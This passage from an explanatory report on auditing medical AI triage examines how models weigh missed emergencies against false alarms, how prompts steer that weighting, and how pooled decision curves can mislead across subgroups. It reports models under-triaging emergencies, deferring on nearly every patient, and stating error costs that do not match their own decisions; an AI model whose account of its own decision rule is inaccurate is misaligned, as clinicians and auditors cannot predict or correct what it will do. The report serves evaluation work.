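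Yamin and colleagues also analysed an expanded set of 1,248 cases, which includes the edge cases and the vignettes that Ramaswamy and colleagues added later. They counted every case between C and D as an emergency. By this definition, ChatGPT Health caught 42% of emergencies with 8% false alarms, and the models with high reasoning had areas under the curve of 0.88 to 0.94. However, about three-quarters of the chatbot's misses were C answers to the original edge cases, and the physicians had accepted C as an answer to those cases. It would be unfair to call these answers mistakes, although they are some evidence of the chatbot's leanings.

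### Default weightings and steering

To estimate how each model weighed missed emergencies against needless visits, Yamin and colleagues fitted a curve to its decisions and stated probabilities on all 1,248 cases. With no instructions about the errors, the models gave missed emergencies moderately to much more weight, depending on the model and the level of reasoning. In most configurations, 80 to 100% of the model's decisions matched the threshold estimated from its curve.

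They then tried steering, which means changing a model's decisions by stating in the prompt how it should weigh the errors. They used seven ratios. One counted the two errors equally, three made a missed emergency 5, 10 or 100 times as bad as a needless visit, and three did the reverse. At 1:100, a needless visit is a hundred times as bad as a missed emergency. A model that followed the ratios perfectly would have a threshold of 99% at 1:100 and 1% at 100:1.

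| Models | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek V4 models, with reasoning | Followed it closely across most of the range |
| GPT-5.4, with minimal reasoning | Followed it |
| GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek V4 models, with little or no reasoning | Hardly moved, and kept a high weight on missed emergencies |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, at every reasoning level | Moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes |

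Because the Claude models respond weakly to the requested ratio, a hospital that asked for 100:1 would get a lower ratio, and would not know how much lower unless it measured the result. Part of the shortfall could come from the test itself, because a threshold of 1% is hard to estimate unless a model gives many patients a probability close to 1%.

The prompt that Yamin and colleagues print lists a numerical cost for each error, tells the model that it has training in decision analysis, and asks it to minimise the expected cost. They nevertheless describe these instructions as plain language that resembles a clinical service's guidance. Telling the model the threshold directly, such as 0.09 for a ratio of 10:1, worked about as well. So several models can apply a formula to their own estimates, but a vaguer request to "err on the side of caution" might not work as reliably.

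### Calibration and local cutoffs

Because most of the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities, a model could follow a 5:1 instruction exactly and still make decisions that don't achieve a 5:1 trade-off. To correct this, Yamin and colleagues propose fitting a cutoff on a modest sample of locally reviewed cases. A hospital could use ordinary software to apply this cutoff to the model's stated probabilities, or convert it into a ratio for the prompt. The software option should suit models that ignore instructions, as long as they rank patients well.

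The size of a "modest sample" depends on how varied the emergencies are. When missed emergencies are weighted heavily, the best cutoff for the reviewed cases often lies just below the lowest probability the model gave to any emergency. In the main analysis, that probability could come from a single vignette, perhaps the symptom-only asthma attack. A hospital that chose its cutoff this way would mostly be fitting it to the model's score for that one patient. It would need many different emergencies to set the cutoff and a second set of cases to check it.

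The calibration results also depend on the definition of an emergency. If a model gives an edge case a 50% chance of needing emergency care, that estimate may match the physicians' own uncertainty. But the expanded set counts every edge case as an emergency, so the model appears to underestimate the risk.

Yamin and colleagues ask for the probability that a patient needs emergency care, which is a judgement about what to do. A physician who considers a 5% risk of respiratory failure enough to send an asthma patient to hospital would say that a patient with that risk definitely needs emergency care. The physicians' labels therefore already depend on how they weigh misses against false alarms. A model with a recovered threshold of 10% acts when it estimates at least a 10% chance that emergency care is needed, but it might act at a much lower probability of respiratory failure. Auditors should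 not compare its threshold with one that clinicians have set for the probability of a disease.

### Does weighting explain the failure?

Yamin and colleagues conclude that an implicit preference against needless referrals can explain much of the under-triage, since even GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, ranked the cases well. When they told GPT-5-mini to weigh missed emergencies five or ten times as heavily as needless visits, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies with no increase in needless visits.

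But weighting alone doesn't easily explain this improvement. Moving along the ROC curve would normally add false alarms, so the original decisions were probably below the curve, as ChatGPT Health's were. If the starting point was the chatbot's 48%, and "50%" means a relative increase, GPT-5-mini caught about 73% of emergencies. It would then have recovered around half of the missed emergencies by closing the gap to the curve, without moving along it.

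An AI can fall below the curve by using different thresholds for similar patients. Suppose the AI in the running example used a 50% threshold for a random half of its patients and a 5% threshold for the rest. It would find 69 of the 100 ill people, with 136 false alarms. A single threshold with the same number of false alarms would find about 81. Yamin and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health may be inconsistent in this way. If so, an explicit ratio might help partly by making its decisions more consistent.

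The operating point isn't evidence of a preference against referrals either. ChatGPT Health sent about 81 of the 576 cases to the emergency department, and 31 of them were emergencies. Of the 495 it did not send, 33 were emergencies. By the bounds given earlier for a single operating point, it could be weighting a missed emergency anywhere from about 1.6 to 14 times as heavily as an unnecessary referral.

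The chatbot and the other models also answered different questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues offered the chatbot four options, including a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours, while Yamin and colleagues asked their models only whether the patient should go to the emergency department now. Someone who thinks an asthma patient should be seen tomorrow can say so in the first test, but in the second must choose between "yes" and a "no" with no offer of later care. Because the threshold for sending a patient to the emergency department depends on the alternative, the difference in wording may explain some of the gap between 48% and 94%.

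The errors also fit another explanation. ChatGPT Health was too cautious with people who could have stayed at home and not cautious enough with emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to choose the middle of the scale, which can't be seen when the four levels are combined into two. They also think the chatbot confused ketoacidosis with ordinary high blood sugar, which would be a gap in its medical knowledge.

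Yamin and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself because the January version is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its system prompt, safeguards or exact configuration. They found that the chatbot's published decisions agreed best with those of GPT-5-mini at medium or high reasoning, so GPT-5-mini is a sensible substitute. But the hidden configuration could have changed the chatbot's probabilities, its weighting, or both.

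A different weighting would probably have caught some of the missed emergencies, but the evidence does not establish that weighting explains most of the failure. Yamin and colleagues have published the probabilities GPT-5-mini assigned to the asthma vignettes, and checking them would help test their explanation. High probabilities would support it, while low ones would suggest that the model underestimated the danger.

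### Fifteen chatbots and psychiatric emergencies

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models differ in their thresholds. It tested 15 models on 112 psychiatric vignettes, including 28 emergencies, and asked them to choose one of four levels of urgency. The models under-triaged in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies, or 5.5%, with a confidence interval of 1.8 to 15.9% that allows for repeated use of the same cases.

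The other 763 wrong answers all overstated the urgency. The models ranked the cases similarly by urgency but used different cutoffs between levels. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate the urgency of other cases more, as we would expect if they were at different points on similar curves.

Weilnhammer and colleagues then fitted a rule for each model that converted its answers into corrected urgency levels. When they applied the rules to newly written messages about the same patients, accuracy improved and no fewer emergencies were caught. A model's tendency to exaggerate urgency therefore seems stable enough to correct, at least when the patients are the same and only the wording is new. The correction has not been tested on new patients.

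### The dispute over answer format

A separate objection to the ChatGPT Health study is that real users don't ask chatbots to answer with a single letter. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) first made this case in March, in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. They tested five models on 17 scenarios of their own, both in the original study's exam-like format and as messages that a patient might type, with free-text answers. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam-like format and 70.1% with the patient-style messages.

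The asthma attack showed the largest effect. When they kept the clinical content the same and changed only the form of the answer, three models that had rarely chosen the emergency letter recommended emergency care every time:

| Model | Emergency care recommended, by letter | In free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
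| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

In a revised version of the paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues added a second study that used the original 60 vignettes, without variations in factors such as race and reassurance. They tested six models and changed the wording of the question and the form of the answer separately.

| Question | Answer | Accuracy, all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
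|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, answer instructions removed | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's wording | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's wording | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

This time free text made the results worse. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their earlier suggestion that natural conversation generally corrects triage failures, and they accept that their design can't show whether the failures come from the format or from the models' abilities. They still argue that the format strongly affects the measured failure rate.

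The definition of a miss helps explain the 50%. The language models that did the scoring gave every one of these free-text answers a C, but many of the answers said something like "get seen today, and go to the emergency department if your ketones are high". In the symptom-only ketoacidosis case, the advice was to check glucose and ketones at once. In Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 model, this is testing first and acting on the result, which is often right when the probability of disease is in the middle range, but the four-letter scale has no option for it.

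A physician who audited a sample of 23 answers rated 20 as safe. The physician also disagreed with the original study's label that the asthma attack required a trip to the emergency department. One physician's opinion does not overturn that of three, but most of the 52% depends on this label.

These results don't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health. With the original wording and letter answers, the six models under-triaged 17% of emergencies, all in the symptom-only asthma case. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say the fair comparison is with ChatGPT Health's answers to the same vignettes without variations, where it under-triaged one of four. Four vignettes are too few to show whether it was worse than the other models. The variations can also change a model's recommendations. On the original ketoacidosis prompts without measurements, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in 8 of 8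 cases when the prompt had no misleading opinion, but in only 1 of 8 when it included one.

Ramaswamy and colleagues do not seem to have published a formal reply, but they had answered a similar objection in peer review. When a reviewer suggested letting the chatbot answer freely, they replied that fixed letters make scoring reproducible, and they listed the format among the study's limitations. OpenAI's defence was similar to the replication's. According to Pulse, OpenAI said the study did not reflect typical use, and Digital Health Insights adds that the company designed the tool for conversations with follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real patients give less complete information than their vignettes, so performance in use is unlikely to be better. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary on the study, lends this some support by describing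 another experiment in which a model's accuracy dropped dramatically when real people supplied the information. Neither side has tested ChatGPT Health in such conversations.

The effect of format also varies between tests. Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated their psychiatric study with one-sentence recommendations instead of letters, and the share of emergencies caught rose only slightly, from 94.4% to 96.2%. A weighting recovered from yes-or-no answers may not apply to a chatbot that replies in paragraphs, so an auditor should test the format that patients will use.

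### Newer models

Several of the tested models already have successors. Anthropic has followed Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 5.5, OpenAI has moved from GPT-5.4 to the GPT-6 series, and Google has followed Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 4. When Weilnhammer and colleagues tried to repeat a few failed trials in August 2026, Grok-3 and Grok-4 were no longer available on the service they used.

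Newer models still miss emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three later models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of the high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. These figures can't be compared directly with the 52%, which came from different cases. To find out whether the newer models weigh errors differently, someone would have to ask them for probabilities as well as decisions. Yamin and colleagues have published their code and data, so repeating their analysis on a new model should be fairly easy.

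## Diagnosis experiments: can a model state or adopt a weighting?

Inferring a language model's weighting from hundreds of decisions is laborious, so a hospital might prefer to ask the model how it weighs missed cases against false alarms, or to tell it what weighting to use. Yamin and colleagues tried both in their May 2026 diagnosis study, and neither worked reliably. They used the same tasks and models as in their tests of stated probabilities. The tasks covered structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying, and the models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout.

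### Deferral as a third option

The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the loss is B for a missed case, H for a false positive and D for deferring, then deferring is best when the probability of illness is between D/B and 1 − D/H.

When the prompt did not mention costs, some models deferred on almost every patient, so their estimated cost of deferring was close to zero. This leaves little evidence about how they weigh the other two errors. Suppose H is 1 and D is 0.01. A model with a 9-to-1 weighting should defer on everyone with a probability between 0.1% and 99%, and a model with a 2-to-1 weighting on everyone between 0.5% and 99%. The two would behave differently only for patients between 0.1% and 0.5%, and a sample of 200 cases may not contain any.

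The prompt asked whether the model could make a decision about the patient and what it would decide if it had to. A "no" to the first question counted as a deferral, and the fit then ignored the answer to the second. An auditor could use those ignored answers to estimate B/H even for a model that always defers.

The first question is also a strange way to measure the loss from deferring. A model might answer "no" because the description has too little detail, regardless of that loss. And if deferring means ordering a test, the loss varies between patients. In Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 model, the expected loss from testing depends on how likely the patient is to be ill.

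### Asking a model for its weighting

To get a self-reported weighting, Yamin and colleagues told each model that it was helping design a clinical decision support system and asked what the relative costs of a false positive, a false negative and a deferral should be. In a second version, the model first read a description of a particular patient.

For each case, they then used the model's stated probability and a set of costs to work out which action would minimise the expected loss, and counted how often the model had chosen that action. The first two rows of the table use the self-reported costs, and the others use costs inferred from the model's decisions under various prompts.

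| Decisions matched by | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | Llama-4 Scout | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported costs, general | 24% | 58% | 55% | 41% |
| Self-reported costs, for the patient | 28% | 58% | 60% | 32% |
| Recovered costs, plain prompt | 82% | 75% | 61% | 73% |
| Recovered costs, reference probability in prompt | 90% | 99% | 91% | 99% |
| Recovered costs, model's own probability in prompt | 87% | 100% | 85% | 95% |
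| Recovered costs, cost instructions in prompt | 77% | 77% | 77% | 74% |

All four models named costs that gave missed cases more weight, relative to false positives, than their decisions did. Describing the patient first did not reliably help.

The largest gap was for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, where the recovered costs matched 98.6% of decisions and the self-reported costs matched none. We would expect this from a model that defers on nearly every patient but reports a high cost for deferring. Even moderate-sounding costs of 1 for a false positive, 5 for a false negative and 1 for a deferral imply never deferring, because calling the patient ill can't cost more than 1. The 98.6% match would then be unimpressive, since always predicting "defer" would do about as well.

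The recovered costs did not always match more decisions than the self-reported costs. For Llama-4 Scout, the self-reported costs for the patient matched 62 to 70% of decisions on heart disease, fever and crying, while the recovered costs matched 50 to 60%. This can happen because the fit selects the costs that make the whole set of choices most probable, and these may not match the most choices. Llama's overall figures favour the recovered costs only because of diabetes. The evidence against self-reports is much stronger for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, whose recovered costs did better on every task.

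The prompts may explain part of the gap. The self-report question is about how much each error should count, while the decision question is about whether the patient is "likely" to have the condition. A model that treats "likely" as "more than 50%" will appear to weigh the errors equally, even if it always answers that a missed case is five times as bad. The heparin survey's question about high risk had a similar problem. A mismatch between a model's answer and its decisions therefore doesn't necessarily mean the self-report is inaccurate, but the hospital still can't use it to predict the decisions.

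Models can do better than this with training. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between things like condos on behalf of 100 invented people, each with random preferences that the training examples never stated. The models then reported the weight they gave features such as ceiling height. These reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that explained their choices. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for people not used in that training.

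*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the models may have been retrieving a stored fact about their preferences rather than monitoring the decision. The difference might not matter to an auditor as long as the report is accurate, but a stored fact could stay the same when a new prompt changes the model's decisions. The auditor would therefore have to check the reports under each prompt.

### Putting a probability in the prompt

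Yamin and colleagues also added a probability of illness to the decision prompt. In one version, they used a reference probability, which for the public datasets was based on how often similar patients had the condition. In the other, they used the model's own estimate from a separate conversation. Consistency rose to between 85% and 100%.

Some of this improvement was to be expected, because the model and the researchers use the same probability when it is in the prompt. With a plain prompt, the researchers compare each decision with a noisy estimate from another conversation.

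Showing models a probability also changed the recovered weighting. Models became more decisive, as if deferring had become worse relative to the other errors, even when the probability was the model's own estimate and so added no medical information. Yamin and colleagues describe this as a change in the model's effective preferences. It could also be a response to the question, because a model that has just read a precise estimate has more reason to answer "yes" when asked whether it can make a decision.

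A hospital that adds a validated risk score to its prompt should therefore remeasure the weighting. It could also skip the model for this step, since one line of ordinary code can compare a good probability with a threshold.

### Telling a model what weighting to use

In the steering test, the prompt listed a numerical loss for each error and for deferring. Yamin and colleagues measured how far the recovered ratios moved from the baseline towards the requested ones, counting each doubling equally. If the baseline weighting is 4 to 1 and the prompt asks for 16 to 1, a recovered weighting of 8 to 1 is halfway there. They classed a move of 80 to 120% of the way as on target.

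The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 with high reasoning was on target most often, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning most often fell short, and Llama-4 Scout most often overshot. DeepSeek R1 moved in the wrong direction most often, but even GPT-5 did so in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. Moves in the wrong direction were more common for the weighting of missed cases against false positives than for the cost of deferring. Some of them may reflect errors in the baseline weighting, which is hard to estimate when a model constantly defers.

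Newer models did better in the triage study by Yamin and colleagues, where several followed the requested ratio closely. That study offered only two actions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the simpler choice.

Both studies wrote the costs in a fixed format, but Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) varied the phrasing in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They gave four older open models the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of diabetes was high or low. Each prompt stated one of 11 cost ratios, from 1:20 to 20:1, in one of three equivalent phrasings.

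To pass the main test, a model had to become more likely to answer "high" when the stated cost of a missed case rose from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm, and more likely to answer "low" when the cost of a false alarm rose by the same amount. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing passed. These were the two larger models, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, with the original phrasing, which compared "the cost of a false negative" with the cost of a false positive. Both failed when the prompt instead described a missed diagnosis as a given number of times "more serious than an unnecessary alert". In many of the failures, a larger number shifted the answers in the same direction regardless of which error it applied to.

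Liu and colleagues could recover both the patient's risk and the direction of the costs from the models' internal activations. The models therefore seem to have had the information they needed but failed to combine it properly, although the cost signal may partly reflect differences in the prompts' wording. None of the four was a reasoning model, and in the triage study smaller models with reasoning turned off also hardly responded to the requested ratio.

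### Predicting what a new weighting would achieve

If a recovered weighting captures something real about a model, it should predict how much the hospital would gain from a different weighting. Yamin and colleagues tested this by comparing predicted and actual reductions in loss.

System A from the running example acts at a 50% cutoff, a weighting of 1 to 1, but the clinicians endorse 9 to 1. If each false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and each missed case as 9, its errors total 55 × 9 + 15 = 510 units. With the same probabilities and a 9-to-1 weighting, they would total 14 × 9 + 164 = 290, so the predicted reduction in harm is 43%. Suppose the hospital then asks for 9 to 1 and System A moves only to a 20% cutoff, or 4 to 1. Its errors now total 28 × 9 + 78 = 330 units, and the actual reduction is 35%.

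Across the models, tasks and cost functions, the predicted reduction correlated at 0.56 with the actual one. When Yamin and colleagues replaced the requested weighting with the one each model had adopted, the correlation rose to 0.91. They conclude that the first prediction was inaccurate mainly because models did not fully adopt the requested weighting, not because their decisions were inconsistent with any weighting.

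The adopted weighting is estimated from the same decisions whose loss it then predicts, so the 0.91 doesn't measure how well it forecasts. A hospital deciding whether to rewrite its prompt would have only the first kind of prediction, which accounts for about 31% of the variation in the actual gains. Deferral may explain part of that 31%. A model that always defers will do badly under any cost function that penalizes deferral heavily, and will gain a lot by deferring less, however it weights the other two errors.

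The same test failed for beliefs. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much each model would gain if the reference probabilities replaced its stated ones and its weighting stayed fixed. They compared this with the actual gain from putting the reference probabilities in the prompt. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when the prediction also used the weighting recovered after the prompt change.

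Constant deferral could produce this failure. If a model defers on everyone and its weighting stays the same, better probabilities should make almost no difference. But including the probability in the prompt led models to start deciding, which could change the loss substantially.

These results weaken one of the main reasons for the audit, which is that separating a model's beliefs from its weighting should tell a hospital which of the two to fix. In these experiments, the separation was moderately useful for predicting the effect of fixing the weighting, but misleading about the effect of fixing the beliefs.

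### How far to trust the estimates

The recovered weightings depend on the models' stated probabilities. As we saw, random noise in those probabilities makes little difference. Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the probabilities change when the prompt first lists the costs of the errors. They should not, because those costs don't affect how likely a patient is to be ill. Llama-4 Scout's answers shifted by about 22 percentage points, compared with about 10 when the researchers repeated the original question. For the other models, the shift was 11 to 16 points, compared with 9 to 11 for repetition.

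Three of the four models also stated probabilities that reflected less of the information behind their decisions when they had read the costs first. The recovered weightings changed little, except for Llama's, but leaving costs out of the probability question is still safer.

The tasks are a more serious limitation. The fever task asks whether a child's temperature is above a set level, which a thermometer could settle, and it isn't obvious what harm a "missed fever" does. Descriptions in the heart disease task can include findings, such as moderate or severe narrowing of the aortic valve, that nearly establish the diagnosis. No treatment or referral follows from any of the diagnoses. Since the right threshold depends on the action and its alternative, a model asked only for a diagnosis has to assume the consequences, and its assumptions may change with the prompt. Some of the instability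 in these experiments might disappear if the prompt specified a real decision, such as whether to order an echocardiogram this week.

The models date from 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The method is easy to repeat, and the mismatch between "should be" and "likely" would be easy to fix.

### Is there a stable weighting to find?

Other experiments suggest that the way a prompt offers a third option can matter much more than the weight it gives to errors. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave small open models factual questions and told them to answer only if their probability of being right exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, the abstention rate fell slightly, by 0.8 percentage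 points, when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, although a higher threshold should have made the models abstain more.

Larger models can do the opposite. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer from a tenth of the reward for a right one to a hundred times that reward. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, but the models tested, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, almost never abstained. They seem to ignore the stakes but not their confidence, since *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models it tested.

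Both studies also applied the threshold outside the model, as Yamin and colleagues suggest for triage. On a set of very hard exam questions with high penalties, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, though abstaining on every question would have scored 0. Moon's outside threshold worked well at 50% when calibrated on the same kind of question, but when calibrated on one set of questions and used on another, it sometimes did worse than the "I abstain" line. An outside threshold guarantees that the hospital's weighting is applied, but the probabilities still have to be right for the hospital's own patients.

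Research on models' broader values has run into the same difficulty that constant deferral creates. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked values such as truthfulness and privacy in the abstract with the choices they made in concrete dilemmas. When models could give neutral answers to the abstract questions, their stated rankings matched their choices better. When they could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few decisive choices were left. Reminding a model of its own stated ranking often made its choices match that ranking less.

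Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a choice in a hypothetical case doesn't reveal a preference. They had 20 models carry out the tasks the models chose, and found that more capable models had more coherent preferences. Yet they count the diagnosis study as a direct assessment of revealed preferences, although its models did not have to act on their choices. The objection matters less for an audit than for a theory of model preferences. A triage chatbot bears no consequences when it sends someone home, so the hospital needs to know what it will recommend, whether or not the recommendation reflects a preference.

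The hospital therefore measures a model's weighting under a particular prompt. If the prompt is fixed and the cases resemble real ones, an auditor can still estimate that weighting and compare it with the endorsed range. If patients type their own messages, the auditor should test many wordings of the same cases and report the spread of thresholds.

The hospital can then judge the spread by how much it reduces net benefit. Given the losses in the running example, a hospital with a 10% threshold might reasonably accept a model whose threshold varies between 10% and 20% with the wording, and reject one whose threshold sometimes rises to 50%.

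## One threshold for people who differ

A model's threshold can vary with the wording of a prompt, and thresholds also vary between people, so a cutoff that suits one person can harm another. Endorsing a single threshold means assuming that everyone weighs the two errors alike, or that an average is good enough. Even people who share a threshold may have different amounts at stake, and adding up their net benefit can then make the wrong strategy look better.

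### People with different thresholds

Suppose half of the patients in the running example have a threshold of 5% (a weighting of 19 to 1), half have a threshold of 20% (4 to 1), and the two halves are otherwise alike. A hospital that wants one cutoff for everybody might average the thresholds, which gives 12.5%, or average the weightings, which gives 11.5 to 1, equivalent to a threshold of 8%.

The hospital can't find the best common cutoff from the thresholds alone, because it also depends on the stakes. The best cutoff is H/(H + B), with H and B averaged over everyone. If finding a case is worth 1 unit to everyone, a false alarm does 1/19 of a unit of harm in the first half and 1/4 in the second, and the best cutoff is 13%. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm to everyone, finding a case is worth 19 units in the first half and 4 in the second, and the best cutoff is 8%.

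A compromise cutoff may lose few net cases. We saw that a 10% cutoff loses fewer than 8 per 1,000 for people with either threshold. But if the two thresholds were 5% and 50%, even the best of the AI's four cutoffs would lose an average of 18 net cases per 1,000, and the whole loss would fall on the people with the 5% threshold.

Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, warn against plotting one decision curve for all patients and reading it at each group's threshold. They give an example with two models and two groups of patients, whose thresholds are 40% and 60%.

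| Net benefit | Read off the pooled curve | Actual, in that group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% group, model I | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| 40% group, model II | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| 60% group, model I | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| 60% group, model II | 0.134 | 0.191 |

Model I is much better for the first group and much worse for the second, but the pooled curve makes it look slightly better for both. Using one pooled curve for both groups works only if they have the same prevalence and the same distribution of predicted risks among the ill and among the well. Kerr and colleagues think this is unlikely for groups whose thresholds differ, and recommend a separate curve for each group.

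### The same threshold with different stakes

Pooling groups can mislead even when they share a threshold. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two groups of 100,000 people, half of whom are ill. The utilities are quality-of-life scores.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and treated | 94 | 79 |
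| Ill and untreated | 34 | 34 |
| Well and treated | 96 | 97 |
| Well and untreated | 100 | 100 |
| Benefit of treating an ill person, B | 60 | 45 |
| Harm of treating a well person, H | 4 | 3 |
| Threshold, H/(H + B) | 6.25% | 6.25% |

Both groups weigh a missed case 15 times as heavily as a false alarm, but both errors matter more in group 1. The model's specificity is 98% in both groups, while its sensitivity is 90% in group 1 and 98% in group 2.

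Net benefit is measured in true positives, so a difference in net benefit has to be multiplied by the value of a true positive to get the difference in utility. Wang and colleagues call that value a − c, which is the same as B in this report:

ΔU = (a − c) × ΔNB

Here ΔNB is the model's net benefit minus that of treating everyone, and ΔU is the same difference in utility.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
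|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit of the model | 0.4493 | 0.4893 | 0.4693 |
| Net benefit of treating everyone | 0.4667 | 0.4667 | 0.4667 |
| ΔNB | −0.0173 | +0.0227 | +0.0027 |
| Value of a true positive | 60 | 45 | |
| ΔU per person | −1.04 | +1.02 | −0.01 |

Pooled net benefit favours the model because group 2 gains more true positives than group 1 loses. But each true positive is worth less in group 2, so average utility favours treating everyone, by 91.50 to 91.49. (The paper prints the sums for the two groups, 183 and 182.98.)

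Treating everyone and using the model for everyone are practically tied, with average utilities a hundredth of a point apart, but neither strategy is right for everyone. Treating everyone in group 1 and using the model in group 2 would give an average utility of 92.01, half a point better than either strategy alone.

### When the two measures disagree

Pooled net benefit and average utility can disagree only if the model helps one group and harms the other. Suppose that group 1 loses net benefit and group 2 gains it. Let n₁ and n₂ be the sizes of the groups, and B₁ and B₂ the values of a true positive. Net benefit then favours the model, while utility favours the alternative, when:

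n₁/n₂ < (gain in group 2 / loss in group 1) < (n₁ × B₁)/(n₂ × B₂)

In the example, the ratio of gain to loss is 1.31, which lies between the limits of 1 and 1.33. If B₁ is smaller than B₂, the limits swap places, and so do the verdicts. Wang and colleagues call the results between the limits the inconsistency region. This region grows as the difference in a true positive's value between the two groups increases, shrinks as one group increasingly outnumbers the other, and disappears if a true positive is worth the same in both.

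They propose a check with three steps:

1. Calculate net benefit separately in each group that matters.
2. If the model is better than the alternative in every group, or worse in every group, accept the pooled result.
3. Otherwise, calculate how different the values of a true positive would have to be to reverse the result, and compare this with what is known about the groups.

The critical ratio in step 3, called the K-value, is (n₂ × ΔNB₂) / (n₁ × ΔNB₁), ignoring the minus sign. In the example it is 1.31, just below the actual ratio of 60 to 45, or 1.33.

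They apply the check to SCORE2, a European model of cardiovascular risk, at a 3% threshold for starting cholesterol-lowering drugs. Compared with treating everyone, SCORE2 has a net benefit 0.00345 higher in women, 0.00160 lower in men, and 0.00092 higher overall. In a meta-analysis, the drugs reduced major vascular events by 28% in men and 15% in women, so Wang and colleagues estimate that a true positive is worth 1.87 times as much in men as in women. This ratio is below the K-value of 2.16, so SCORE2 is still better overall than treating everyone. It would not be if the drugs reduced events in women by less than 13%.

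Wang and colleagues assume the same 3% threshold for men and women in their case study, which is hard to reconcile with such different benefits. If the drugs harm both sexes equally but help men 1.87 times as much, a 3% threshold for men implies one of about 5.5% for women. Keeping both at 3% assumes that a needless prescription does only about half as much harm to a woman as to a man. They intend the case as an illustration, not clinical advice, but it suggests that thresholds will often differ between groups that treatment helps or harms to different degrees.

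Miscalibration can produce this kind of conflict. In group 1 of the invented example, 9.3% of unflagged people are ill. That is above the 6.25% threshold, so by Hoessly's rule treating everyone in the group is better than following the model. Across both groups, 5.8% of unflagged people are ill, which is below the threshold, so the problem doesn't show in the combined figure. Wang and colleagues note that a well-calibrated model should never do worse than the default strategies, so recalibrating the model within each group would remove the conflict. But recalibration would not help an auditor comparing two AIs, because one well-calibrated AI can be better for men and another for women.

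### How much evidence a subgroup needs

Andrew Vickers, Ben Van Calster and Ewout Steyerberg took the opposite view in a 2017 letter. According to Wang and colleagues, the three argued that drawing different conclusions for different subgroups requires compelling evidence, and that evaluators should start with the curve for the whole population because subgroups often contain few patients.

Sampling error makes this a serious objection. With 1,000 patients, the 95% interval for the loss from System A's cutoff was 25 net cases wide. The differences for SCORE2 are only 1.6 net cases per 1,000 in men and 3.5 in women. The K-value is a ratio of two such differences, so it can be even less certain than either. An auditor who tests enough subgroups will also find, by chance, some that the AI appears to harm.

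Wang and colleagues reply that pooling is riskier here than in a drug trial. A trial's average effect is still a correct average when the drug works better in some patients than in others, but pooled net benefit can favour the strategy with the lower average utility. They accept the whole-population curve as a starting point when subgroup data are sparse, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do next. An auditor could choose a few groups in advance, because they are large or because the auditor has good reason to think their stakes differ, and report the uncertainty for each. If a group's sample is small, that is a reason to collect more data on it rather than assume the pooled result applies.

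### Fairness between groups

Researchers who study algorithmic fairness often compare error rates between groups. One common criterion, equalized odds, requires an AI to have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate in every group. This requirement can conflict with using one threshold for everyone.

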